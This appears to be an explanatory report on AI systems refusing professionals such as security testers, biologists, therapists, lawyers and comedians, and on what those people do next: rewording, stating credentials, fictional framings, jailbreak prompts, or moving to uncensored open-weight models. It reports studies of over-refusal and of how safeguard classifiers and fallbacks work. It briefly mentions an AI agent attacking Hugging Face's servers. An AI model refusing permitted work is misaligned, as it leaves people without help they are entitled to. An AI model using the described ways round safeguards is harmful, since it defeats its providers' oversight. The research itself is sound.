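# What professionals do when AI systems keep refusing them: workarounds, model switching and the safety value of refusal

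## Refusals and the ways around them

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request on safety grounds. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, build in refusals so that their systems do not help people write ransomware, culture dangerous pathogens or harm themselves. Some people ask about these subjects for ordinary professional reasons. They include virologists, therapists with suicidal clients, crime novelists, and penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own networks. When the purpose is legitimate and the answer would do little or no harm, the refusal is an over-refusal. What these professionals do next affects safety as well as convenience, because some of their options move the work to where the provider cannot see it.

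### Where a request can stop

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, where the provider can screen and log its use. The model can refuse a request, a separate filter can block it, or the provider can divert it to a weaker model.

When the model itself refuses, it does so because its developers trained it to decline certain kinds of request, and the refusal appears as ordinary text. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page written for its early-2026 coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company trained that model to refuse.

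A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them, regardless of how the main model would have responded. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller automated systems that detect when someone requests a restricted task or when the main model produces something harmful. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services as well as the user's messages. An analyst who uploads a log full of an intruder's commands can therefore trigger the filter without typing anything alarming. OpenAI also considers a user's recent activity. If its systems flag a run of cybersecurity or biology requests as risky, it may temporarily add checks to every request that user makes to some GPT-5.6 models, on any subject.

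A fallback model is an older or weaker model to which a provider sends requests that its safeguards flag, so that the user still gets an answer. OpenAI sent flagged GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2. Anthropic sends flagged security requests from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may also block them. Users see a notice about the switch and can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

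When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one restriction weakened the model's answers on AI development work with no notice to the user, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. For Opus 5.5, the company now describes a visible fallback for such work.

Which of these mechanisms causes the most refusals will vary by field and product. Some evidence comes from biology, where Wintermute (2026) and fifteen co-authors ran 16 combinations of model and agent software through a set of research tasks. They found that the provider's filters, which acted before the model started to reason, triggered refusals most often. When a user responds to a refusal by explaining the purpose of the work, the model may never have received the original request.

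### Why legitimate work gets caught

Security shows the difficulty most clearly, because defenders and attackers use the same techniques and the same vocabulary for them. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four bands:

- prohibited use, such as building ransomware, where attackers gain far more than defenders;
- high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing and exploit development;
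- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign use, such as debugging and patching.

Anthropic acknowledges that the high-risk band covers the daily work of security professionals. It says that legitimate and harmful requests in this band differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and who authorised it. It still expects to block these requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

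The trouble extends into the milder bands because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A classifier makes errors in both directions, so its designers set a very cautious threshold and accept that it will flag some harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When it redeployed the model with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output because, it says, false positives are rarest there. It does not charge for those its cybersecurity classifier blocks, which implies that security users encounter more false positives.

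AI systems can't simply believe a user who claims to be an authorised tester, because attackers make the same claim. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (July 2026) notes that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches had tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence. Without a reliable way to tell who is asking, a system falls back on surface features of the request. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), a study of student teams defending live networks in a competition, David Campbell of Scale Labs reports that attack-related vocabulary was the strongest signal of refusal, ahead of intent or authorisation.

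The same ambiguity arises wherever a profession handles dangerous material. A therapist asking which warning signs precede a particular method of suicide uses words that a person in crisis might use, and a threatening letter written for a thriller reads like a real one. In biology, Wintermute's team tested 61 routine analyses, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional scenarios that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and many configurations refused legitimate work at least as often as the concealed hazards. In those configurations, refusals burden biologists without selectively blocking the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

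### What a refused person can do

The options differ in how much effort they take and in who can still observe the task.

| Response to a refusal | Who can see the task afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reword or narrow the request | The original provider, along with the earlier attempts |
| State credentials or authorisation | The original provider, which cannot verify the claim from the text |
| Invent a fictional or educational framing | The original provider, though the framing may hide the purpose |
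| Use a known jailbreak prompt | The original provider, which may recognise the technique |
| Try another hosted model | The company that runs the new model |
| Apply for vetted access | The original provider, now with a checked identity |
| Move to an open-weight, uncensored or specialised model | Nobody outside, if it runs on the user's own machine; otherwise whoever hosts it |
| Do the work by hand | No AI provider |
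| Give up | No task remains to see |

A workaround is any change to a refused request meant to get an answer from the same system. Examples include rewording the request, stating credentials, inventing a framing and using jailbreak prompts (unusual prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). The milder kinds overlap with the providers' own advice. OpenAI tells users whose request fails to try again with a narrower scope, a defensive goal and no unnecessary exploit detail, but warns that new wording does not change what it allows. Anthropic says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. Whether an edit clarifies or disguises the request depends on whether it makes the description of the job more or less accurate.

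Under vetted access, a provider loosens safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI says that the defenders it approves get fewer classifier refusals.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that its publisher or a third party has altered to refuse little or nothing. A specialised model has been trained or adapted for one profession, such as security, medicine or fiction writing, and may be hosted or downloadable.

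Even when a model is hosted, its provider can't always see how it is used. Some business customers have arrangements that keep the provider from recording their requests, and others reach the model through another company's platform. Botcrawl reported that OpenAI may restrict access to a more permissive security model through both routes because it can see less about who is using the model and why.

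Displacement occurs when someone takes a refused task to another model, tool or method. Over-refusal means that the refusal itself was unjustified, and either can occur without the other. A biologist who drops a question after an unjustified refusal has experienced over-refusal but not displacement. If a hosted model rightly refuses a criminal's request and the criminal then downloads an uncensored model, only displacement has occurred. Better-calibrated classifiers would help the biologist but would not stop the criminal from switching models.

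Many people switch models for reasons unrelated to refusals, which makes it hard to measure how much switching refusals cause. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news report, describes security researchers leaving locked-down American models for open ones, partly because open models run locally. That would appeal to anyone holding a client's confidential data, whether or not a model had refused them. CNA also cites lower cost as an attraction of the Chinese open models.

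### What the evidence can show

Prompt logs provide the best evidence of how often refusals happen. Campbell's team examined 2,390 real interactions from the student competition, all of them defensive, and found outright refusals in 12.2%. Such logs can also show repeated attempts at the same request, but they don't show whether the person then switched to another provider. Students competing under time pressure may also ask for help differently from salaried staff.

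Providers hold far larger logs but tend to publish only shares of all traffic. OpenAI, for example, expected its measures on GPT-5.3-Codex to affect a very small portion. Because most people don't do security work, measures that affect a tiny share of traffic could still affect a large share of a penetration tester's work. Benchmarks such as the biology one avoid this problem by fixing the tasks, but they show how systems treat a chosen list of requests rather than what working biologists encounter.

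Experiments give better evidence of cause, because the researcher decides who gets refused. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each had 18 exchanges with a system that refused never, occasionally or often. They preferred correct answers, then invented ones, then refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The system refused because it lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons, so these findings apply to safety refusals only by analogy. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested safety guardrails in an experiment and found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. Dissatisfied users might plausibly leave, but neither experiment shows anyone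 leaving. To test whether refusals displace work, researchers would have to choose at random which professionals are refused, let them use their other tools and record where the work went.

In interviews, people give reasons in their own words. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, draws on interviews suggesting that safeguards often restrict benevolent biology work. The largest set of interviews is Anthropic's. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an automated interviewer, and 80,508 people did. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 11.7% of them worried about overrestriction, a category that includes paternalism in general as well as the blocking of legitimate uses. The respondents were volunteers and active users, so anyone who had already quit Claude over refusals was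 unlikely to be among them. The figure also comes from a question about how AI might develop in ways contrary to respondents' values, not about what they did after a refusal.

First-person accounts can show that a particular sequence of events happened. Hugging Face, the AI company whose servers an AI agent attacked in July 2026, said it turned to an open-weight Chinese model after leading American ones declined to analyse the attack. Such accounts give detail that a survey would not, but they don't show how common these experiences are. They also come from people with a grievance or, in Hugging Face's case, a business built on open models. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who said of using frontier AI in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration." One quotation cannot show whether his experience is typical.

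Counts of models indicate how many are available. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining open models running on internet-accessible machines, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax carried as *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). They found hundreds of instances whose operators had explicitly removed the guardrails. They could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. Such a count covers only machines exposed to the internet and omits the operators' reasons, so it doesn't distinguish a malware analyst whom other models refused from a hobbyist or a fraudster. It can indicate potential for harm, but measuring actual harm would require knowing what people obtained from the models and what they did with it.

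### The practitioner surveys

No one appears to have published a representative survey of security professionals, biologists or general users whom AI systems have refused. It is less certain that no such survey exists for law, medicine or fiction. The gap is surprising in security, where surveys of AI use are common and many people could encounter refusals. Bugcrowd, a company that connects hackers with firms wanting their systems tested, surveyed over 2,000 hackers for its 2026 report and found that about 82% used AI in their work.

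The most promising source was the annual survey by SANS, a security training institute. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 practitioners and a separate group of 57 senior leaders. SANS asked which AI tools organisations use, what they use them for, how often AI guidance had misled them and how they govern AI use. The share using AI in red-team work, which simulates an attacker and is the kind of work that classifiers flag, rose from 33% to 61% in a year. Some 32% of respondents said that their organisation uses open-source AI tools, but the report doesn't explain why, and it includes no question or result on refusals or on switching because of them. The 32% is therefore not evidence that organisations chose these tools to avoid refusals, particularly as 34% also reported custom in-house models and 53% Microsoft Copilot.

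An expert quoted in SANS's report says that telling staff not to use AI "just drives usage into the shadows", but the remark is about employers' bans, and the survey does not test it. The survey does show that hidden switching would be easy, because 39% of respondents described their organisation's use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy. The sample was limited to people whose organisations were using AI or planning to, and SANS (2026) lists 14 corporate sponsors, including Google and Microsoft.

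Pentest-Tools.com, which sells security-testing software, surveyed a group closer to the people most likely to meet refusals. For *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), it questioned 158 practitioners on 17 and 18 June 2026. All of them already used AI-assisted tools, so the survey excluded anyone who had abandoned such tools, and only 18%, fewer than 30 people, were penetration testers or red-teamers. Asked about their biggest frustration, 51 of 156 named false positives, hallucinated exploits or fabricated findings, by far the most common answer. The company published no figure for refusals, so it is unclear whether any respondents named them.

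Practitioners in the survey used AI much more for scanning and discovery (74.1%) than for exploitation (36.7%) or the steps after a break-in (25.3%). Pentest-Tools.com attributes the drop to caution, since a botched exploit can damage a live system. But Anthropic also expects to block exploitation, and the privilege escalation and lateral movement that follow it, on Fable 5. Some testers may have chosen not to use AI for exploitation, and others may have asked and been refused. The survey did not ask about refusals, so the published results do not separate the two groups.

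## Studies of refused users, therapists and comedians

Outside security, researchers have studied refusals directly. They have questioned comedians, mental health professionals and people seeking emotional support, run an experiment with paid volunteers, and analysed votes on a website that compares chatbots. Only the comedians are known to have met refusals while working on their own professional material.

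### After a refusal in mental health support

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025. Of these, 32 had used language models for mental health support and 21 worked in the field, mostly as therapists, counsellors, psychiatrists or psychologists. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted a reply as a refusal if it openly declined or if it steered the conversation elsewhere and so failed to give what the user could expect in context.

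Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal. Some of these look like over-refusals. One man remarked that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and the system replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He told the interviewers that he knew he could see a doctor and that he felt infantilised.

The users who described what they did next responded differently. One came to accept the refusals. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and he added that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another told himself that the machine was only trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me." A third, who used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide, asked about ritual uses of a prayer, and ChatGPT replied that it could not break curses for her. After refusals from ChatGPT she moved to Gemini, Google's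 chatbot, a clear case of displacement from one hosted model to another. She said Gemini could not go as deep as she wanted but "could guide me somehow."

Another user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because a blunt refusal at least showed her that something she said had triggered the system. This is relevant to workarounds because people can hardly reword a request or take it elsewhere if they don't realise that a safeguard was triggered. But she spoke of it as a way to understand what was going on, and did not describe rewording anything.

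Tang and colleagues asked the professionals whether they knew of clients whom a model had refused, then had them judge refusals that other people had received. For the survey, the researchers wrote seven scenarios based on 18 incidents, most of them unhappy, from news articles and social media posts. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant neither helpful nor harmful, professionals rated the refusals at 4.07 on average and users at 3.64. The ratings varied widely within both groups, and with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance.

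The professionals interviewed generally supported sending people in crisis to human care, though several thought a refusal could feel like abandonment. One therapist, discussing a user who had asked where to find methamphetamine, understood why a system would disengage but said that in a clinic she would ask what the person was seeking. A trainee described how clinicians grade suicide risk by asking about plans, means and earlier attempts, with more concern at each step.

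These opinions concern refusals to people in distress. A psychologist may well approve of them and still resent a refusal that blocks her own work. The study contains no account of a model refusing a professional's own clinical question, so it can't show whether therapists reword, switch models or give up. Its participants were also volunteers, some recruited through Reddit forums on AI and mental health, and people with a memorable refusal to report may have been more likely to take part.

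### Why the style of answer outweighed the motive

The experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* gives firmer evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled both the answer and the reason for asking. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and each person judged eight question-and-answer pairs, giving 3,840 judgements. The questions were worded neutrally. For a question about which methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions, the researchers told each participant to imagine being either an IT specialist protecting a company or an intruder trying to get past its defences.

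GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the answers in advance in five styles. A direct refusal declined without elaborating. An explained refusal gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave general information but left out the usable detail without saying so. Full compliance answered the question.

The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, added up from the regression coefficients in the paper.

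| Style of answer | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

The best predictor of satisfaction was how closely the answer matched what the participant expected to be told. The paper's measure of effect size was 0.733 for that match and 0.000 for the assigned motive. The study's design helps explain this result. Nothing in the question revealed the motive, so the pretend specialist and the pretend intruder had both asked something innocuous and wanted an answer, and a refusal blocked them equally. Participants even judged the ethics of a reply largely by its style, and the motive added almost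 nothing.

The motive may also have been too weak to affect the results. The researchers could not confirm that people stayed in role, and a volunteer imagining a company network loses nothing when the chatbot refuses, while an IT specialist facing a real intruder has a deadline and a reason to be angry.

The paper's figures don't support its claim that participants with malicious roles reacted more negatively to refusals than those with benign roles. The claim rests on individual terms in a regression that also includes a variable for whether the system had refused the right person. In this design, the motive and the answer together determine that variable, so the terms can't be interpreted separately. Adding up all the terms for each group reverses the result for direct refusals. Participants with benign roles were about 0.65 points less willing to use the chatbot again than those with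 malicious ones. People therefore did react more negatively to unjustified refusals, although the gap between a direct refusal and partial compliance was far larger, at about 1.8 points.

The researchers recommend partial compliance as the refusal style that best keeps users engaged, but it hides from professionals that the system has held something back. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, but they never had to use the answers, so they had no chance to discover what was missing. A tester who receives a vague reply about a vulnerability may assume the model knows no more and never think of applying for vetted access or asking elsewhere. Partial compliance could therefore reduce switching while leaving the work worse.

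When the researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models used partial compliance less than any other style of refusal. The reward models they tested, which score candidate answers during training, also often ranked it last. All of these systems are now old, so the finding may not describe the refusals professionals meet today.

### What refusals cost in Chatbot Arena

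Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request of their own choosing, see answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons to see how users judged refusals.

To find refusals, Pasch first searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which produced about 6,700 comparisons. A single annotator labelled the answers in 1,750 of them by hand. The labels separated refusals on ethical grounds, including safety and legality, from technical ones, such as having no access to current prices. Disclaimers, where the model raised a concern but still attempted the task, had a separate label. Pasch then trained a smaller language model on the labelled answers and used it to label the rest. Its labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the answers held out of training.

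| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won the vote | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

The wins don't add up to 100% because many votes were ties. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal cut the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after controlling for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers. Users got no help in either case, so the difference suggests that they object to more than the missing answer. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment on the person asking.

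An ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by only about 7 points. Voters evidently tolerated stated reservations as long as the model then did the work. This weakens the case for partial compliance, since it suggests that a system can be open about its limits and still keep most of its users' goodwill. The results for disclaimers and partial compliance aren't strictly comparable, because only a disclaimer can come with a complete answer.

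Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point rise in the win rate, and refusals worded more like the request also did slightly better. These are correlations, and longer refusals may have won more often because they offered more useful alternatives.

Pasch also ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool left 70% of them unflagged. Many of the unflagged requests were for things like light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of votes when the request was unflagged, 11% when it was flagged, and 15% when the tool classed it as illicit. The 70% may reflect a good deal of over-refusal by the models of that period, but it doesn't measure over-refusal directly because the tool classifies a request's content, not its purpose.

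Pasch dropped every conversation with more than one turn, about 7,500 comparisons, partly because follow-up messages could include jailbreaks or added context. That made the votes easier to interpret, but it excluded anyone who had reworded a refused request and tried again, which is the behaviour that matters most for workarounds. The voters were also visitors to a benchmarking site who gave no occupation, so the results can't separate out people who were using the models for work.

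### Comedians whose fictional framing was true

A person who wants dangerous information may pretend to be writing a story. Comedians and novelists who say they are writing one are telling the truth, so if the system still refuses, they cannot describe their work any more honestly.

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten took part in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten took part online later. Each spent about 45 minutes writing with a language model, filled in questionnaires and then joined a group discussion. The models were ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Google's Bard. All are long obsolete, so their particular refusals don't show how current models behave.

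The comedians ran into moderation when they tried sexually suggestive material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One, whose act has dark passages, said the system had responded as though the comedian were suicidal and "just stopped giving me anything." Another had written a comic monologue about Asian women and got back a statement about respect and inclusion. A third asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and received one. Several objected that writers often draft crude or unkind material and cut it later, but the filter was removing it before they had seen the draft.

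Only one comedian described a workaround. This participant could not use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and "had to find another way to say the same thing." The rewording changed the language of the piece without disguising its purpose, which was comedy throughout. The participant thought this burden would fall mostly on people of colour, for whom such subjects were more likely to matter. A security analyst who replaces an alarming technical term with a milder one loses some precision, but for a comedian the exact word may be the point of the joke.

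One comedian wanted performers to set the filters themselves, and another argued that writers moderate their own work anyway. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that artists could adapt open models to their needs, but they report no comedian who had done so or who had switched models because of a refusal.

The workshop gave the comedians little opportunity to switch tools. The researchers supplied the model in Edinburgh, and although the online participants chose their own, 45 minutes is little time to abandon one tool and learn another. Comedians who had already stopped using AI because of refusals would have been ineligible. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, had also predicted complaints about censorship and prepared questions on moderation, so the discussions can't show how often comedians would have raised the subject unprompted.

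The comedians also had complaints besides refusals. Many found the jokes bland, and the models averaged 54.6 on a standard index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. Participants commonly used the models for a rough structure and wrote the funny parts themselves. If any of the 20 had later given up on AI, poor jokes would have explained it as well as moderation.

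App reviews suggest that frustration over fiction extends beyond comedians. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) reports that 55% of reviews expressed dissatisfaction with content policies and 28% were positive. In the same study, 23% of users complained that censorship limited mature or violent narratives, while 6% thought that moderation let too much through. People write reviews when they feel strongly, so reviewers may not represent all users, and a complaint about violent stories could come from a novelist or from someone using the app for fun.

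### Dislike and switching

Of these studies, only the Chatbot Arena analysis measured behaviour on a large scale. Users voted between two responses already on the screen, so choosing the alternative to a refusal took one click. Someone who switches models in the middle of a job has to find another that will answer, perhaps pay for it, move files across and check that an employer or client allows it. The 4% win rate of refusals against normal answers shows how unattractive a refusal is when another answer is already available, but not how many people would go to the trouble of switching.

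The experiment asked participants what they intended to do. Those who met a direct refusal rated their willingness to use the chatbot again at 2.51 out of 7, but the product was fictional and they had no need to keep using it. The comedians used real models, but their response to moderation is known only from the discussion afterwards. In the only reported switch, a user seeking support for herself recalled in an interview that she had moved from ChatGPT to Gemini.

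How often people are refused probably matters as much as how much they dislike it. In Chatbot Arena, about one answer in 38 was an ethical refusal, so a user could dislike every refusal and still find the model worth using. Campbell's student defenders met outright refusals in about one interaction in eight. People who are refused that often have more reason to look for workarounds. Security workers have described their attempts in more detail.

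## Stated authority, rewording and invented framings among cyber defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 student exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend systems against professional hackers. The students had permission to do everything they asked about, but that doesn't make every refusal an over-refusal, because some answers could still do harm elsewhere. For example, one refused request quoted in the paper was for a tool that would work equally well for an intruder.

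Each exchange is one request and one reply, so the data can't show what a student did after a refusal. The researchers did all the rewording in the study.

### What the models refused

The replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. All three date from 2024, so the refusal rates describe an earlier generation of models.

| Group of requests | Share refused |
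|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell describes the 12.2% as outright refusals in his blog post on the study, but in the paper the figure also includes polite deflections and answers too vague to act on.

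The attack vocabulary was a list of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without these words as semantically equivalent, but they compared different requests and report no attempt to match them. They also mention rewriting requests to remove the attack words, which would have been a better test, but they report no result.

The percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the 11 words. Those requests account for about 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals need another explanation. To look for one, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole request ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. A classifier that used only whether the request contained attack words or a statement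 of authority did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seem to have reacted to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones. If so, replacing one alarming word with a milder one might not have made a student's request much less likely to be refused.

The refusal rates for particular tasks are less reliable than they look, because the researchers sorted requests into tasks by keyword and don't say how many fell into each. The type of task predicted refusals barely better than guessing, which suggests that the tasks with the highest rates contained few requests. The 43.8% rate, for example, could come from seven refusals in 16 requests.

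An automatic detector counted refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained "unable to", even if the model was only unable to see the user's network and went on to give full instructions. It also counted any reply that contained "potentially malicious", which is a normal way to describe malware.

Three of the researchers checked the detector by reading 200 replies. The detector had marked 50% of them as refusals, and the researchers marked 35%. The detector and the researchers agreed on 80% of the replies, so about 35 of the 100 replies it flagged were not refusals, and it missed about five that were.

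The overall refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues report is probably about right, though they conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds. Their detector flagged only 12.2% of the full data, so the sample in which it flagged half was presumably balanced on purpose. In the full data, the replies it didn't flag outnumber the flagged ones by about seven to one, so the refusals it missed would roughly cancel out the false alarms, leaving the true rate at about 12%. The comparisons between groups are less reliable, because false alarms probably cluster in replies about malware and exploits.

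The study doesn't show whether refusals hurt the students' defence either. The researchers set out to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result.

### Did stating authority backfire?

Some students mentioned that they were defenders or that the work was part of a competition. The models refused 21.8% of these requests, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers had a language model remove the statement of authority from requests while keeping the technical task, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest, but didn't test, that a justification may confirm that a request is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts.

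The gap between 21.8% and 11.6% is only a correlation. Students may be more likely to mention permission when their request sounds like an attack than when they have a routine question about a firewall. Requests that mention permission would then draw more refusals even if mentioning it had no effect.

The researchers also defined authority loosely. Their keywords included "authorized" and "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), but also "our network" and "competition". Even so, the published figures imply that only about 110 to 135 of the 2,390 requests matched any of them. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0% for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a statement of authority, is based on about five refusals among about ten requests.

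The rewriting experiment was meant to change the wording of requests without changing the task, so it could have settled the matter. But Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting only the requests that the models had refused, and they don't report resending any of them unchanged. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a borderline request may be refused once and accepted the next time with no edit. If the researchers retried only refused requests, the refusal rate could have fallen even if the rewording had no effect, and it could not have risen.

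The drop to 13.7% means roughly ten requests, somewhat over a third of those refused, got an answer on the second attempt. Without a control group of requests resubmitted unchanged, nobody can tell how many of the ten succeeded because of the new wording. Rewriting also sometimes changed the request itself. In the example the researchers print, the new version still presents the task as part of a contest but gives it a different purpose.

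Campbell adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described an attack already under way, but he gives no figures. He says the benefit disappeared when the request also included attack vocabulary or a claim of authority.

So there is little sign that stating authority helped these students, but the study doesn't establish that it hurt them.

### Newer tests of stated context

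*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on much newer models. The benchmark has three requests for each of 430 software vulnerabilities: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Security experts rated how far each proof of concept would take an attacker. The researchers classed requests for explanations and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and the rest as risky.

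For 50 of the vulnerabilities, they added a short statement of context before each request. It presented the job as coursework, as work by the software's own security team, as an authorised test for a client, or as a benchmark run. Three of the five models they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changed little. The other two moved in opposite directions:

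- Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful. It answered 39 of the 73 safe requests when they came without context, and between 27 and 37 when they came with it. It refused every risky request throughout.
- GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive. It refused 42 of the 77 risky requests without context, and between 16 and 39 with it.

The coursework statement had the largest effect in both models. Saebo and colleagues ran each request only once, so chance could explain a difference of two or three answers, but probably not a fall from 42 refusals to 16.

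Whether GPT-5.6 Terra's behaviour is a fault depends on who is asking. "Risky" describes what the answer would enable, regardless of who receives it. A penetration tester with a client's written permission may have a good reason to want a working exploit, so the extra help would be an improvement for them, but an attacker could type the same statement and get the same help.

The main part of the study suggests that context often changes so little because most refusals come from the providers' filters, as they did in the biology tests by Wintermute's team. Across the seven closed-weight models, filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the 5,614 refusals, and the main models themselves explicitly declined only 28 times. Five of the seven refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit.

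Working up to a request gradually made little difference either. When the researchers let GPT-5.6 Terra carry its earlier analysis of a flaw into the later requests, total refusals on the 50 vulnerabilities fell from 44 to 41.

The cleanest evidence that stating a role can backfire comes from law. Courts and law firms often run small open-weight models on their own machines to keep case files confidential. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 1,000 harmless questions about subjects such as violence and crime. They asked every question with no introduction, then with the user introduced as a defence lawyer, then as counsel to a national supreme court. They also tried a standard jailbreak introduction. They turned off randomness in the models' answers, so a second attempt alone was unlikely to change the outcome.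 This avoids the main weakness of the rewriting experiment at Scale AI.

| Model | No introduction | Defence lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Both legal roles clearly raised refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus but barely affected Qwen. Gemma and Apertus refused the polite lawyer more often than the user who openly tried to switch off their restrictions.

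The researchers also asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 passages of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama refused 18.8% of the passages when the user gave no introduction and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none in either case.

Kucherenko and colleagues got similar results when they reworded the two legal roles, so the effect is less likely to come from one particular phrase. But they didn't try an irrelevant role, such as a gardener, so something other than the legal claim may explain the effect. For Gemma, at least, not every introduction raises refusals, because the jailbreak introduction did not.

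A small 2025 test, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, found the same mixed pattern for a different profession. Models were asked to turn harmful requests into harmless ones of similar length and technical level. Across 100 items and three runs, adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave incomplete answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

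These findings don't show that stating credentials generally backfires. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models and found that the user's stated identity changed the length of answers but did not weaken the safety caveats. A professional who switches models can't know in advance whether truthfully saying who they are will help, do nothing or make matters worse.

### Invented framings and jailbreak prompts

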